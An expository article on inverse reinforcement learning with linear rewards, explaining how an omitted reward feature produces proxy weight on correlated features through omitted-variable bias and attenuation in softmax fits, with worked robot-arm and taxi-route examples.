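# Proxy weights in inverse reinforcement learning when a reward feature is missing

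## Linear rewards learned from demonstrations, and what happens when a feature is missing

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring an agent's goals from a record of its behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward function, a rule that scores each situation and action, and searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from the behaviour and searches for a reward function that would explain it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formalised the problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), and engineers have since used IRL to teach helicopters difficult manoeuvres and to predict the routes of taxis. In much of this work the reward is a weighted sum of a few quantities that an engineer picked beforehand, such as speed or distance to an obstacle. If the demonstrator also cared about something that is not among them, the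 reward has no term for it, and some of its influence appears as misplaced weight, called proxy weight, on quantities correlated with it.

### Demonstrations, features and linear rewards

The usual setting is a Markov decision process, a model of step-by-step decisions. It consists of a set of states (the situations that can arise), a set of actions, the probability of each next state after each action, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less, and a reward function. An IRL learner has all of this except the reward function. Instead, it has demonstrations, which are sequences of states and actions (trajectories) that a person produced while doing the task. Kang (2026) points out in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* that such a log contains states, actions and next states but no rewards, which makes the problem an inverse one.

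People demonstrate a task because its reward is hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, the curb, pedestrians, speed, a mild preference for the middle lane and a dislike of changing lanes too often. Abbeel and Ng were both competent drivers, but they did not believe they could specify a reward for "driving well". *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) adds that an optimiser may exploit a badly written reward in ways its designer never intended.

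The argument for learning a reward, instead of training a program to copy the demonstrator's action in each state (behaviour cloning), is that a reward transfers to new environments. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, observe that a slight change in the environment can make a copied policy (a rule from states to actions) useless, while the reward behind it still applies. Transfer is also why a wrong reward can do harm, since a learned reward is meant to be optimised in new environments.

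A feature is a number computed from a state, an action or a whole trajectory, such as path length or distance to a laptop. Its feature count is its sum along the trajectory, or its discounted sum. A linear reward gives each feature a weight, so that a trajectory τ with feature counts f(τ) earns

R(τ) = w·f(τ) = w₁f₁(τ) + w₂f₂(τ) + …

Two trajectories with the same counts earn the same reward, however much they differ in other ways. In *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, for example, Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) took GPS traces of 25 Pittsburgh cab drivers, covering over 100,000 miles, and reduced each route to 22 counts. These were the miles on each class of road (by type, speed and number of lanes) and the number of turns of each kind. The researchers expressed the fitted weights in seconds of driving, so a turn or a mile of local road counted as some number of seconds,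 and each extra road segment counted as 1.4 seconds. Linear rewards are attractive mainly because a person can read weights like these.

### Two ways to fit the weights

The first fitting method matches feature counts. Because the reward is linear, a policy's expected reward is w multiplied by its average feature counts. A policy with the same average counts as the demonstrator's therefore earns the same reward as she does, whatever w is, so the learner need not know w. Abbeel and Ng's algorithm alternates between finding the weights under which the demonstrator outperforms every policy found so far by the widest margin and computing the best policy for those weights. It stops once the margin is small. They state that the procedure need not recover the true weights. It guarantees only performance close to the demonstrator's, and only if her reward is a weighted sum of the listed features.

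The second idea is a model of the person. A softmax demonstrator picks each available option with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward:

P(τ) = exp(w·f(τ)) / Σ exp(w·f(τ′))

where the sum runs over every trajectory τ′ that she could have chosen. (Other names for the same model are Boltzmann-rational and noisily rational.) An option whose reward is one unit higher is about 2.7 times as likely, and options with equal reward are equally likely. Maximum entropy IRL, the method of Ziebart and colleagues, picks the weights that make the observed demonstrations most probable under this model. The slope of the log-likelihood with respect to a weight works out to the demonstrator's average count of that feature minus the count that the model predicts, so at the best fit the two agree. Maximum likelihood under the softmax model is thus a way of matching feature counts, with the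 addition of a probability for every option. On withheld taxi trips the likeliest route under the model shared 78.8% of its distance with the route the driver took, against 72.4% for a prediction based on travel time alone.

Many papers multiply the reward in the softmax model by a factor β that represents how consistently the person chooses. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) note in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* that doubling all the weights and halving β leaves every probability unchanged. With β fixed at 1, as in the formula above, large weights may therefore mean strong preferences or merely consistent choices.

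The other concerns the source of the randomness. Economists have long used the same formula, under the name discrete choice, to model job choices and purchases. In their version the person always picks the best option, and her choices look random only because the analyst cannot see everything that influences them. Kang proves that, with a standard assumption about how the unseen influences are distributed, this model and the softmax one produce identical behaviour, so they cannot be distinguished using a log of states and actions. A missing feature is an unseen influence of this kind. But the standard assumption makes the unseen influences independent from one option to the next, and a real missing feature need not be. For example, routes that avoid traffic noise tend to have other things in common.

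### Why feature lists are short and incomplete

Feature lists are kept short mainly because demonstrations are scarce. *FLEX*, a system for correcting robots' feature lists described in *Flexible Language-Guided Representation Editing for Adaptive Robot Behavior* (2026), assumes that a robot learning on the job must consider only a low-dimensional set of possible rewards, because its user will supply only limited data. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022) give a theoretical reason in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showing that the weights are easier to determine when there are fewer features. Experts often write the features by hand, while others learn them from data or have a language model propose them. In the standard setup, someone still fixes the list before the fitting begins.

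Someone has to guess which features the demonstrator cares about. Bobu and colleagues note that the designer of a household robot may not know how a future owner wants it to treat her possessions. Sometimes the designer could name the concern but has no way to measure it. For example, a human driver thinks about what the other cars are doing, while the car has distance sensors and cameras. The taxi study has this gap too. Ziebart and colleagues write that drivers trade off time, safety, stress, fuel and maintenance, yet none of their 22 counts measures safety or stress directly. If drivers avoid some roads because those roads are stressful, that dislike can enter the fitted reward only through the weights on road type, lanes or turns.

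Bobu and colleagues also give an everyday example. A robot arm moves cups from a shelf to a kitchen table, and a person guides it by hand to show how she wants it done. The robot's three features are efficiency (measured by squared speeds along the path), the cup's distance from the table, and the cup's closeness to a laptop. The person wants the cup kept away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance to a person, so no setting of its three weights can express that preference. They tested this case on a robot arm, and the results are described below with the other robot experiments.

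### Omission and ambiguity

The fitted weights can be wrong here for two reasons that people often confuse. One is omission, where the feature that matters is not on the feature list. The other is ambiguity, where the feature is on the list but the demonstrations do not distinguish it from another feature.

In the kitchen example, let f be the cup's distance from the laptop and g its distance from the person's body, each summed along the path, and let her true reward be w·f + u·g. Suppose she doesn't care about the laptop (w = 0) but wants the cup kept away from her body (u = 2). During the demonstrations she sits at the laptop, so f and g are nearly equal on every path the arm could take.

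The first problem, ambiguity, can arise with both features on the list. Since f = g on every path, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. The pairs (0, 2), (2, 0) and (1, 1) give every path the same reward and therefore the same probability. Even a thousand more demonstrations from the same chair would not favour the true pair, but a few with her standing at the sink would.

If g is removed from the list, the learner fits a single weight, ŵ = 2, to the laptop. This weight predicts her choices perfectly, but all of it is proxy weight (ŵ − w = 2). When she gets up to lay the table, the robot keeps well away from the unattended laptop and may carry hot coffee past her elbow. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias, and their formula for its size also applies to rewards. If the engineer then collects demonstrations from all over the kitchen, so that the two distances are unrelated,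 the fitted weight on the laptop falls to zero, its true value. This improves the robot's behavior because it no longer avoids laptops for no reason, but it still ignores the person. The model has no feature that can represent her preference of 2, so her careful detours look like random variation.

In theory, too, more varied data usually resolves ambiguity about the reward. Ng and Russell found that many rewards fit any observed policy, including the reward that is zero everywhere. Rolland and colleagues recall that, for a softmax demonstrator in a single environment, one can choose any long-run value for each state and construct a reward that reproduces her behaviour exactly, so there are as many free parameters as states. *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning* (2021) shows that observing the same preferences under two suitably different sets of dynamics and discount factors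 is typically enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. Rolland and colleagues turn this into a condition that can be checked on a computer, with a version for linear rewards. They also show that no number of environments will identify an unrestricted reward if some part of the state, such as the weather, evolves regardless of what anyone does. They therefore restrict the reward to a weighted sum of chosen features. Their result then assumes that the true reward is such a sum, which is false when a feature it depends on is omitted.

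Recent work on robots reduces ambiguity about the reward by choosing the extra data well. Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, consider a person whose demonstrations pass a laptop at widely varying distances. She may not care about the distance, or she may have been too busy keeping a cup upright to control it. Their robot identifies features that vary widely across demonstrations, tells her what they are and asks for new demonstrations with those features in mind. Ngui, McBeth and Amato (2026), in *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning*, note that a single push on a robot's arm changes many features at once. They let the person move an object in the scene while the robot's motion stays fixed, so that only the object can explain the edit. Both methods separate candidates well, but Merker and colleagues state that they start with a list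 of candidate features, and their questions concern the features on it.

*Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations* (Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla, 2018) uses a small example to show how badly learning from demonstrations can fail when a feature is missing. Five cells lie in a row, with rewards of −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The demonstrator moves to the right-hand end and then shuttles between the last two cells, earning an average of 0.75 a step. The learner's only feature is whether the agent is in the middle cell. If the starting cell is random, a policy that moves left and shuttles between the first two cells visits the middle equally often, so it matches the demonstrator's feature count but earns an average of −0.75 a step. More demonstrations of the best policy do not help the learner. Haug and colleagues conclude that teaching by demonstration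 alone gives no general guarantee under such a mismatch, so they have the teacher supply missing features as well.

Most omissions are milder than that. Abbeel and Ng show that if the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features plus a remainder, the learner's policy falls short of the demonstrator's by at most a multiple of the remainder's largest absolute value in any state. With one omitted feature the remainder is u·g, so the shortfall is small if u·g is small in every state. This bound applies only to performance in the environment where the demonstrations took place, not to the learned weights or their use elsewhere.

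Varied data also helps reveal that a feature is missing. Bobu and colleagues expect that a robot will often mistake a missing feature for slight noise, because some setting of its weights explains each single input fairly well. They expect that only much more input will rule out every setting. Even then, a poor fit shows that something is missing but not what. In *FLEX*, a user's remark such as "Don't spill coffee on my laptop!" prompts a language model to add the feature, and demonstrations then set its weight.

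Someone who uses or evaluates a fitted reward has a list of features, a fitted weight ŵ for each, and sometimes the demonstrations. The weights alone don't show whether a feature is missing. The task is to estimate how much of each ŵ reflects the demonstrator's weight w and how much is a proxy for a missing feature, then decide which weights to interpret as the demonstrator's preferences and in which new situations a machine can safely optimise the fitted reward.

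## The omitted-variable formula applied to rewards

In ordinary regression, a short formula gives the size and sign of the misplaced weight. Suppose that an outcome y depends on two quantities,

y = w·x + u·z + noise,

and that an analyst with no record of z fits y to x alone. Here x plays the part of an observed feature and z the part of the omitted one. If each variable is measured from its own average, the least-squares slope is

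ŵ = Σxy / Σx²

where the sums run over the data points. Replacing y with its true expression gives

ŵ = w + u·(Σxz / Σx²) + (Σx·noise / Σx²).

The last term shrinks towards zero as data accumulate, provided the noise is unrelated to x. The fraction in the middle is the slope from a regression of z on x, which is the average change in z that goes with a one-unit change in x. Calling it δ, the fitted weight tends to

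w + δu

and the proxy weight is δu. More data of the same kind makes the estimate of w + δu more precise, but brings it no closer to w.

Statisticians call an exact version of this result *Cochran's formula*. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a regression textbook, presents it as pure algebra that holds in any dataset, whatever the noise is like. The short regression's coefficient on x equals the long regression's coefficient, w, plus δu, where u is the long regression's coefficient on the omitted variable z. The textbook compares this to the chain rule in calculus. When x rises by one unit, y changes by w directly and by a further δu because z tends to move as well. The part of z that does not move with x ends up in the residual.

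### The sign rule

The bias is nonzero only if both u and δ are nonzero. An engineer can safely leave out a quantity the demonstrator does not care about, even if it closely tracks a listed feature. If she cares about the omitted quantity but it is unrelated to the listed features, their weights are not biased, although the model still cannot represent that preference. When both u and δ are nonzero, their signs determine the direction of the bias.

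| | Omitted feature rises with the listed one (δ > 0) | Omitted feature falls as the listed one rises (δ < 0) |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator likes the omitted feature (u > 0) | learned weight too high | learned weight too low |
| Demonstrator dislikes the omitted feature (u < 0) | learned weight too low | learned weight too high |

"Too high" here refers to the weight's signed value, not its magnitude. If the true weight is −3 and the proxy weight is +2, the learned weight is −1, and the demonstrator seems to dislike the feature less than she does. With a proxy weight of +4, the learned weight would be +1, and she would seem to like it. Economists who fit choice models to purchases sometimes find a positive weight on price, as if buyers enjoyed paying more, because expensive products tend to be better in ways the data do not record.

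The usual textbook example is a regression of wages on years of schooling. Basu (2018), in *When Can We Determine the Direction of Omitted Variable Bias*, explains that ability probably raises wages and is probably positively correlated with schooling, so omitting it makes the estimated return to schooling too large.

### Several listed features

With several listed features, δ has one coefficient for each, obtained by regressing the omitted feature on all the listed features together. Each coefficient is a partial slope, the change in the omitted feature associated with a one-unit increase in one listed feature while the others stay fixed. A partial slope can have the opposite sign to the pairwise correlation, so a table of pairwise correlations can mislead an engineer about how the omitted feature's weight will spread across the listed ones.

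Suppose a driver dislikes turns (−1 each) and tunnels (−3 each) and is indifferent to highway miles. Four routes are available, and the feature list omits tunnels.

| Route | Turns | Highway miles | Tunnels | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 1 | −4 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 |
| D | 3 | 2 | 1 | −6 |

Tunnel routes have more turns on average (two against one), so tunnels and turns are positively correlated. The slope of tunnels on turns is 0.2, so if turns are the only listed feature, the learned weight on turns is −1 + 0.2 × (−3) = −1.6. This is lower than the true weight of −1, as the sign rule predicts.

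If highway miles are added to the list, the partial slopes are −1 for turns and 2 for highway miles, because on all four routes the number of tunnels equals twice the highway miles minus the turns. The weight on turns becomes −1 + (−1) × (−3) = +2, and the weight on highway miles becomes 0 + 2 × (−3) = −6. These weights reproduce all four rewards exactly, but anyone who read them would wrongly conclude that the driver enjoys turning and hates highways.

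Routes B and C show how this happens. They have the same highway mileage, and the one with the extra turn avoids the tunnel. Once the regression holds highway miles fixed, more turns therefore mean fewer tunnels. Adding a feature that the driver doesn't care about increased the error in the weight on turns from 0.6 to 3, so adding features does not always make the weights more accurate.

With two listed features, the correlations are enough to give the sign in advance. By a formula in *Linear Model and Extensions*, the partial correlation of the omitted feature with turns has the sign of

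(its correlation with turns) − (its correlation with highway miles) × (the correlation of turns with highway miles).

For the four routes, the expression equals 0.45 − 0.71 × 0.95, or about −0.22. It can also be far from zero when the first correlation is zero, so a feature can receive proxy weight even if it has no simple correlation with the missing one.

The sign of the proxy weight is harder to predict when several features are missing, because the weight is then the sum of a product δu for each missing feature. Knowing the signs of the products settles the sign of the sum only if they all agree. Basu calculates that if the signs were random, this would happen one time in sixteen with five omitted variables, and he advises against arguing from the direction of the bias. His advice is sound for someone who suspects only that the feature list is incomplete, but it seems too strict for someone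 with good reason to suspect one particular missing feature, since the signs of u and of the partial slope then determine the sign of the proxy weight.

### From choices to reward differences

When the formula is applied to a reward, y is the demonstrator's reward, which is not observed, but the demonstrator's choices give information about differences in reward. Under the softmax model, the log of the ratio of two options' probabilities equals the difference between their rewards. If a driver takes one route 73% of the time and the only alternative 27% of the time, the first route's reward is higher by about ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 1.

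*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) shows that in a task with many steps, the log ratio equals the difference between two Q-values, where an action's Q-value is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of everything that follows. Economists usually separate the immediate reward from the future value by choosing an anchor action in each state, whose reward they take as known. In Kang's example, a bus company decides when to replace engines, and the anchor is replacement, at the known cost of a new engine. How often the company replaces an engine in each state, together with the probabilities of moving between states, determines the value of every state. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each Q-value leaves the immediate reward.

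The analyst can then run a regression on the recovered rewards. For every state and every action other than the anchor, let y hold the action's reward minus the anchor's, and let a row of the matrix X hold the corresponding differences in the listed features. EconIRL's *Reward Projection and Feature Rank*, a page of documentation for a software package, sets out what happens next. If the feature differences can reproduce y exactly and no column of X is a combination of the others, there is one set of weights. If some column is such a combination, many sets fit equally well, which is the ambiguity of the kitchen example when both distances were on the list. If no set of weights reproduces y, the result is a weighted projection, the weights that come closest to y in squared error:

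ŵ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWy

W is a diagonal matrix that sets how much each comparison counts, and is unrelated to the reward weights w. The expression generalizes Σxy / Σx² to many features.

Now suppose the true reward has an omitted term. Then y = Xw + uz, where z holds the differences in the omitted feature between each action and the anchor. Substituting this gives

ŵ = (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀW(Xw + uz) = w + u·(XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWz = w + δu.

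The formula is the same as in regression, except that δ is now the set of partial slopes from a weighted regression of the omitted feature's differences on the listed features' differences. The sign rule and the warning about partial slopes apply unchanged.

Because the formula uses differences, an omitted feature matters only if it varies among the options in a situation. For example, rain that falls equally on every route cancels out. The differences also include options the demonstrator turned down. An engineer who computes δ from the demonstrated trajectories alone will generally get the wrong number, because the demonstrator's preferences selected those trajectories.

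A missing feature can be an interaction between features the model already includes. In a small example in *Leveraging Factored Action Spaces for Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2023), an agent chooses left or right and also up or down, and one combination, right with up, earns an extra amount. A model that gives each of the four directions its own reward but omits the interaction has omitted-variable bias in the remaining terms. If all four combinations count equally, the estimated advantage of right over left increases by half the extra amount, as does that of up over down. If the choices were whether to give each of two drugs, the model would make each drug look useful by itself when only the combination helps.

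### What the weighting does

When the feature list is complete, the choice of W makes no difference to the answer, because y = Xw exactly and any weighting that leaves the weights determinate returns w. When a feature is missing, W helps decide where the weights end up. With one listed feature,

δ = Σω·Δf·Δg / Σω·Δf²

where ω is the weight on a comparison, usually its frequency, and Δf and Δg are the differences in the listed and omitted features.

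In the kitchen example, only the laptop distance is on the list, and the true weights are the same as before (w = 0, u = 2). When the person sits at the laptop, a path one unit further from it is also one unit further from her. When she sits across the table, such a path is one unit closer to her. If 90% of the comparisons come from the first seat and 10% from the second, δ = 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and the learned weight on laptop distance is 1.6. If the proportions are reversed, the weight is −1.6 and the robot will bring cups close to the laptop, even though her preferences are the same.

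The proxy weight depends on how much the compared paths differ as well as on frequency, because Δf enters squared. If the paths compared from the second seat in the 90–10 split differ three times as much in both distances, each of those comparisons counts nine times as much. The two seats then balance, and the proxy weight is exactly zero. A few demonstrations with widely spaced alternatives can therefore outweigh many with similar ones.

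*Models as Approximations, Part I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) shows that if the average outcome is not a linear function of the listed variables, the best-fitting slopes depend on which values of those variables appear in the data. A missing feature can cause this dependence even when its relation to the listed feature is stable. For example, if distance from the person rises with distance from the laptop and then levels off, demonstrations that pass close to the laptop will give a larger δ than demonstrations that pass far from it.

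The slopes also vary from one random sample to the next, even with no noise at all. Two engineers who recorded the same perfectly consistent demonstrator on different days could thus report different weights, and the conventional standard errors would not cover the gap properly. In a regression on homelessness in 505 Los Angeles census tracts, Buja and colleagues found that the t-value of one variable, the share of industrial buildings, was 2.8 by the conventional formula and about 1.5 by one that does not assume the linear model is right. (A t-value is an estimate divided by its standard error, and analysts commonly treat values above about 2 as significant.)

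### Where the analogy stops

The projection formula holds exactly for any values of y. In a wage regression y is measured, but in IRL the analyst infers it from choices, and that inference can go wrong in several ways that don't arise in the wage example.

Sampling error is severe for options that the demonstrator rarely picks. If she takes one of two routes 9 times out of 10, the estimated difference in reward is ln 9 ≈ 2.2. At 8 times out of 10 it would be 1.4, and at 10 out of 10 it would be infinite. The data give no estimate for options she was never offered. Similarly, *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that when rewards are learned from people's judgements between pairs of options, the data determine reward differences only for the comparisons they cover.

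The anchor can also be wrong. Suppose the bus company's manager dislikes the disruption of taking a bus off the road, and the model has no term for it. The recovered differences are still correct if the disruption is equally bad in every state. But if it is worse in some states than in others, the assumed reward for the anchor is off by an amount that varies by state, and the error spreads to the other actions according to where each one leads. This error cannot be detected from the fit, since Rawat and Rust note that a model with a wrong anchor still reproduces the choices perfectly. An omitted feature can thus enter y through the anchor as well as through its own differences.

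Analysts can rely less on a single anchor action by fixing an average reward over the actions in each state, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) does. In medicine, this average could come from historical outcomes under standard care. The method estimates the choice probabilities and then recovers the rewards by regression. But its guarantees assume the softmax model. Under that model, any behaviour in which every action has a nonzero probability is consistent with some reward. The method therefore returns a well-defined reward even for a person who does not choose that way, and it may not be her real reward.

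Suppose the recovered reward differences are y = Xw + uz + e, where uz is the missing feature's contribution and e is the error from a wrong model of the person. The learned weights then contain an extra term (XᵀWX)⁻¹XᵀWe, just as if e were another omitted feature. An engineer therefore cannot tell from an odd weight alone whether a feature is missing or the model of the person is wrong.

The derivation also differs from common practice because it assumes that the analyst first recovers a reward difference for every pair of options and then fits the weights. Maximum entropy IRL fits the weights directly to the choices, so the weighting W comes from the choice probabilities, which depend on the reward. Maximum entropy IRL is also affected by the part of the omitted feature that the listed features do not predict. In least squares that part goes into the residual and does not change the weights,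 but in a softmax model it can shrink every weight towards zero.

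## The proxy weight when the demonstrator is modelled as a softmax chooser

A result similar to the least-squares formula ŵ = w + δu holds for maximum entropy IRL and can be derived with a few lines of calculus. The two agree when the omitted feature matters little to the demonstrator. When it matters a lot, the softmax fit also shrinks the weights, which follows from the same calculus.

### The fit equates average feature counts

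Suppose for now that the dynamics are deterministic, meaning that each action has one certain result, so that choosing actions amounts to choosing a trajectory. The demonstrator is a softmax chooser who cares about the listed features f and the omitted feature g:

P_true(τ) = exp(w·f(τ) + u·g(τ)) / Z_true

Here Z_true is the sum of the numerator over all available trajectories. The learner has no g and fits

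P_fit(τ) = exp(ŵ·f(τ)) / Z_fit

With plenty of demonstrations, the average log-likelihood of a demonstration is

L(ŵ) = ŵ·E_true[f] − log Z_fit

where E_true is an average over the demonstrator's choices. As in any maximum entropy fit, the slope of L is the demonstrator's average count minus E_fit[f], the average count under the fitted model, so at the maximum the two agree:

E_fit[f] = E_true[f]

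This moment condition holds whether or not the feature list is complete. The curvature of L is −Cov_fit(f), the negative of the features' covariance matrix under the fitted model, so the condition has at most one solution unless some combination of the listed features is the same for every option.

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start from such a condition. They look for the most random policy whose average feature counts match the demonstrator's, and the reward weights are the Lagrange multipliers, the penalties needed to enforce the match. On this reading, the weight on laptop distance is whatever penalty makes the policy's average laptop distance equal the demonstrator's, and the calculation doesn't use the demonstrator's reason for keeping that distance.

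Matching the counts guarantees the learner only the listed part of the demonstrator's reward. With g missing, the fitted model falls short of her by

u·(E_true[g] − E_fit[g])

and this is never negative. To see why, add up (P_true − P_fit)·(log P_true − log P_fit) over all the options. Both factors always have the same sign, so the total is at least zero. The terms in f cancel because of the moment condition, and only the shortfall remains. So even in the environment where she gave the demonstrations, the fitted model never gets more of what she wants from g than she does, and it gets strictly less unless it reproduces her choice probabilities exactly.

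### How the weight moves as the omitted preference grows

Now let u rise slightly while w stays fixed. Options with more g than average become more likely, and the probability of each one changes at the rate P_true(τ)·(g(τ) − E_true[g]). The demonstrator's average count of f therefore changes at the rate Cov_true(f, g), the covariance of the two features over her choices. By the same calculation, E_fit[f] changes by Cov_fit(f) for each unit of ŵ. The moment condition has to keep holding, so

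Cov_fit(f)·dŵ/du = Cov_true(f, g)

dŵ/du = Cov_fit(f)⁻¹·Cov_true(f, g)

With one listed feature, the right-hand side is the covariance of f and g divided by the variance of f. At u = 0 the list is complete, the two models coincide and ŵ = w. The ratio is then exactly the slope δ from a regression of g on f, so for small u

ŵ ≈ w + δu.

"Small" refers to the differences in reward that g makes among plausible options, which should be well below one unit.

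The regression runs over the available options, and each option counts in proportion to its probability. A covariance is also a sum over pairs of options,

Cov(f, g) = Σ P(τ)·P(τ′)·(f(τ) − f(τ′))·(g(τ) − g(τ′)),

with each pair counted once. The product of the two probabilities thus sets how much each comparison counts. An option whose reward is five units below the best has a probability under 1%, so it hardly affects δ. For a very consistent demonstrator, whose weights are all large, the slope depends almost entirely on the few options that come close to her favourite.

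The slope equals the correlation between f and g times the ratio of their spreads, sd(g)/sd(f). A listed feature that barely varies among the plausible options can therefore get a very large proxy weight. This weight has little effect during the demonstrations but a large effect in places where the feature varies more. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) treats the wider problem of maximum-likelihood reward learning with a wrong model of the person. It assumes that the data are rich enough to rule out ambiguity, and derives both instability and stability results. When the omitted preference is weak, reward inference is stable if the listed features vary plenty, but can be unstable if one of them does not.

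The positive price weights that economists sometimes find are easy to notice. Fernández Antolín, Stathopoulos and Bierlaire (2014), in *Exploratory analysis of endogeneity in discrete choice models*, point out that the bias is not always so obvious. If a model of travel choices has a term for cost but none for comfort, the weight on cost may have the right sign but be too close to zero. Such a weight looks reasonable, but it still makes the forecasts less accurate.

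### The options within each situation

Demonstrations usually come from many situations. Ziebart and colleagues treated every taxi trip as its own decision problem, because each has its own destination, and fitted one set of weights to all of them. The moment condition then equates averages over all the trips, and both covariances in the derivative become sums of covariances computed inside each trip:

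Σₛ Cov_fit,s(f)·dŵ/du = Σₛ Cov_true,s(f, g)

where s runs over the situations. Differences between one trip and another drop out, since no driver chooses between a route to the airport and a route to the station.

This can give the proxy weight the opposite sign to the one the demonstrations suggest. Suppose a driver makes two kinds of trip equally often, with two sensible routes for each. The feature list includes miles but omits difficult junctions.

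| Trip | Route | Miles | Difficult junctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short | direct | 2 | 2 |
| Short | detour | 3 | 0 |
| Long | direct | 10 | 8 |
| Long | detour | 11 | 6 |

Let her true weights be −1 per mile and −0.3 per junction. On either trip the detour is worth −1 + 0.6 = −0.4 relative to the direct route, so she takes it about 40% of the time. In a log of her driving, miles and junctions rise together, because long trips have more of both. The slope of junctions on miles over the routes she drove is about +0.7, and an engineer who used it would predict a learned weight of about −1.2. Within each trip, however, one extra mile always avoids two junctions, so δ = −2. The weight that the learner actually fits is −1 + (−2) × (−0.3) = −0.4. She seems to mind distance much less than she does. (With two options per situation and the same ratio between the differences every time, the result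 is exact for any u.)

δ therefore depends on a list of what the person could have done, and someone has to draw up that list. Sifringer, Lurkin and Alahi (2020), in *Enhancing Discrete Choice Models with Representation Learning*, write the standard choice model with a separate choice set for each individual, and the denominator sums over that set alone. For trajectories, the full set is usually too large to enumerate. To save time, Ziebart and colleagues fitted their model on a fixed class of reasonably good paths rather than on all possible ones. This is sensible, but the class then determines Cov_fit(f). If it left out the detours that avoid difficult junctions, the learner would have nothing to compare the direct routes with.

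People also choose some of their own situations. Fernández Antolín and colleagues mention that people who favour public transport tend to live where access to it is good, so their travel times are shorter. A log of their commutes would contain few cases of slow public transport. Similarly, a person who dislikes carrying hot drinks past others might set up her kitchen so that she seldom has to, and the data would then lack the few awkward layouts that would separate the two distances.

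### Attenuation

Omitting a feature that is unrelated to the listed one does not bias the learned weight in least squares, but in a softmax fit it can still shrink that weight towards zero.

In the derivative, when two options differ by Δf and Δg, the covariance within a situation is p(1 − p)·Δf·Δg, where p is the probability that she takes the first. Suppose she likes both features, and that across situations Δf and Δg are independent and equally likely to be positive or negative. When one option is better on both features, she nearly always takes it, so p(1 − p) is close to zero. When one option is better on f and the other on g, she takes each about half the time, so p(1 − p) is near its maximum of ¼. The situations in which the features conflict therefore count for more, and the total covariance is negative as soon as u is above zero. The learned weight on f equals w when u is zero and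 falls as u grows. If she dislikes g, the same reasoning applies with the signs changed, and the weight again moves towards zero.

The demonstrator sometimes gives up f to get g. A learner without g can explain these choices only by inferring that she doesn't care much about f.

Econometricians have studied the two-option case for decades under the name of the logit model. Cramer (2006), in *Robustness of Logit Analysis*, retraces an argument that Yatchew and Griliches published in 1985. In a logit model the person has a hidden score for each choice, made up of the listed influences and a random disturbance. The data cannot fix the scale of this score, so by convention the disturbance has a variance of π²/3 ≈ 3.29. Dropping a relevant variable moves its contribution into the disturbance, which becomes larger. To bring the variance back to 3.29, the model must scale everything down, including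 the remaining coefficients. In the notation for rewards, and for an omitted feature unrelated to the listed ones,

ŵ ≈ w / √(1 + u²·var(Δg)/3.29)

If the omitted feature's contribution to the reward difference between two options, u·Δg, has a standard deviation of one, the weights shrink to about 88% of their true size. With a standard deviation of two, they shrink to 67%.

Cramer then tested the formula by simulation. He generated 3,000 choices from two independent variables with equal coefficients, refitted the model without one of the variables, and repeated this 100 times. The formula predicts that the remaining coefficient will shrink to about 0.70 of its original value. On average it shrank to 0.665 when the omitted variable was normally distributed, and to between 0.605 and 0.69 for the five other distributions he tried. The formula slightly understates the shrinkage because the omitted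 variable becomes part of the disturbance, which then no longer has the logistic shape that the model assumes.

Medical statisticians see the same effect in randomised trials, where random assignment makes treatment unrelated to age, severity and all other patient characteristics. According to *Inconsistent treatment estimates from mis-specified logistic regression analyses of randomized trials* (2014), omitting such covariates biases the estimated treatment effect in a logistic model, however large the trial, but not in a linear one. The early approximations for the size of this bias work only when some of the coefficients are small, much like the approximation ŵ ≈ w + δu.

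Omitting a feature does not always attenuate the remaining weights. *Omitted Variables and Misspecified Disturbances in the Logit Model* (2005), an earlier version of Cramer's paper, mentions an argument by Lee that the other coefficients are unaffected if the omitted and retained variables are independent among people who made the same choice. A similar exception applies to trajectories when every situation offers every combination of f and g. Then exp(w·f + u·g) splits into a factor for f and a factor for g, the demonstrator's choice of f follows exp(w·f) exactly, and the learner recovers ŵ = w for any u. Attenuation comes from having to trade one feature against the other. A robot arm moving through open space has thousands of paths and may come close to having every combination available, while a taxi driver with two sensible routes has at most two combinations to choose from.

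Attenuation is often harmless. If the omitted feature is unrelated to all the listed ones, the weights shrink roughly in proportion, which preserves their ratios and the ranking of options. The demonstrator looks less consistent, as if her β were lower. In Cramer's simulations, the average effect of the remaining variable on the probability of a choice was 0.129 both before and after he dropped the other variable. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves a related result for maximum causal entropy, the version of the softmax model that allows for chance. If the learner has the wrong value for how much the demonstrator randomises, the learned reward still ranks policies correctly, but no other mistake in the model is safe in this way. Proxy weight changes the ratios between weights, so this result does not cover it.

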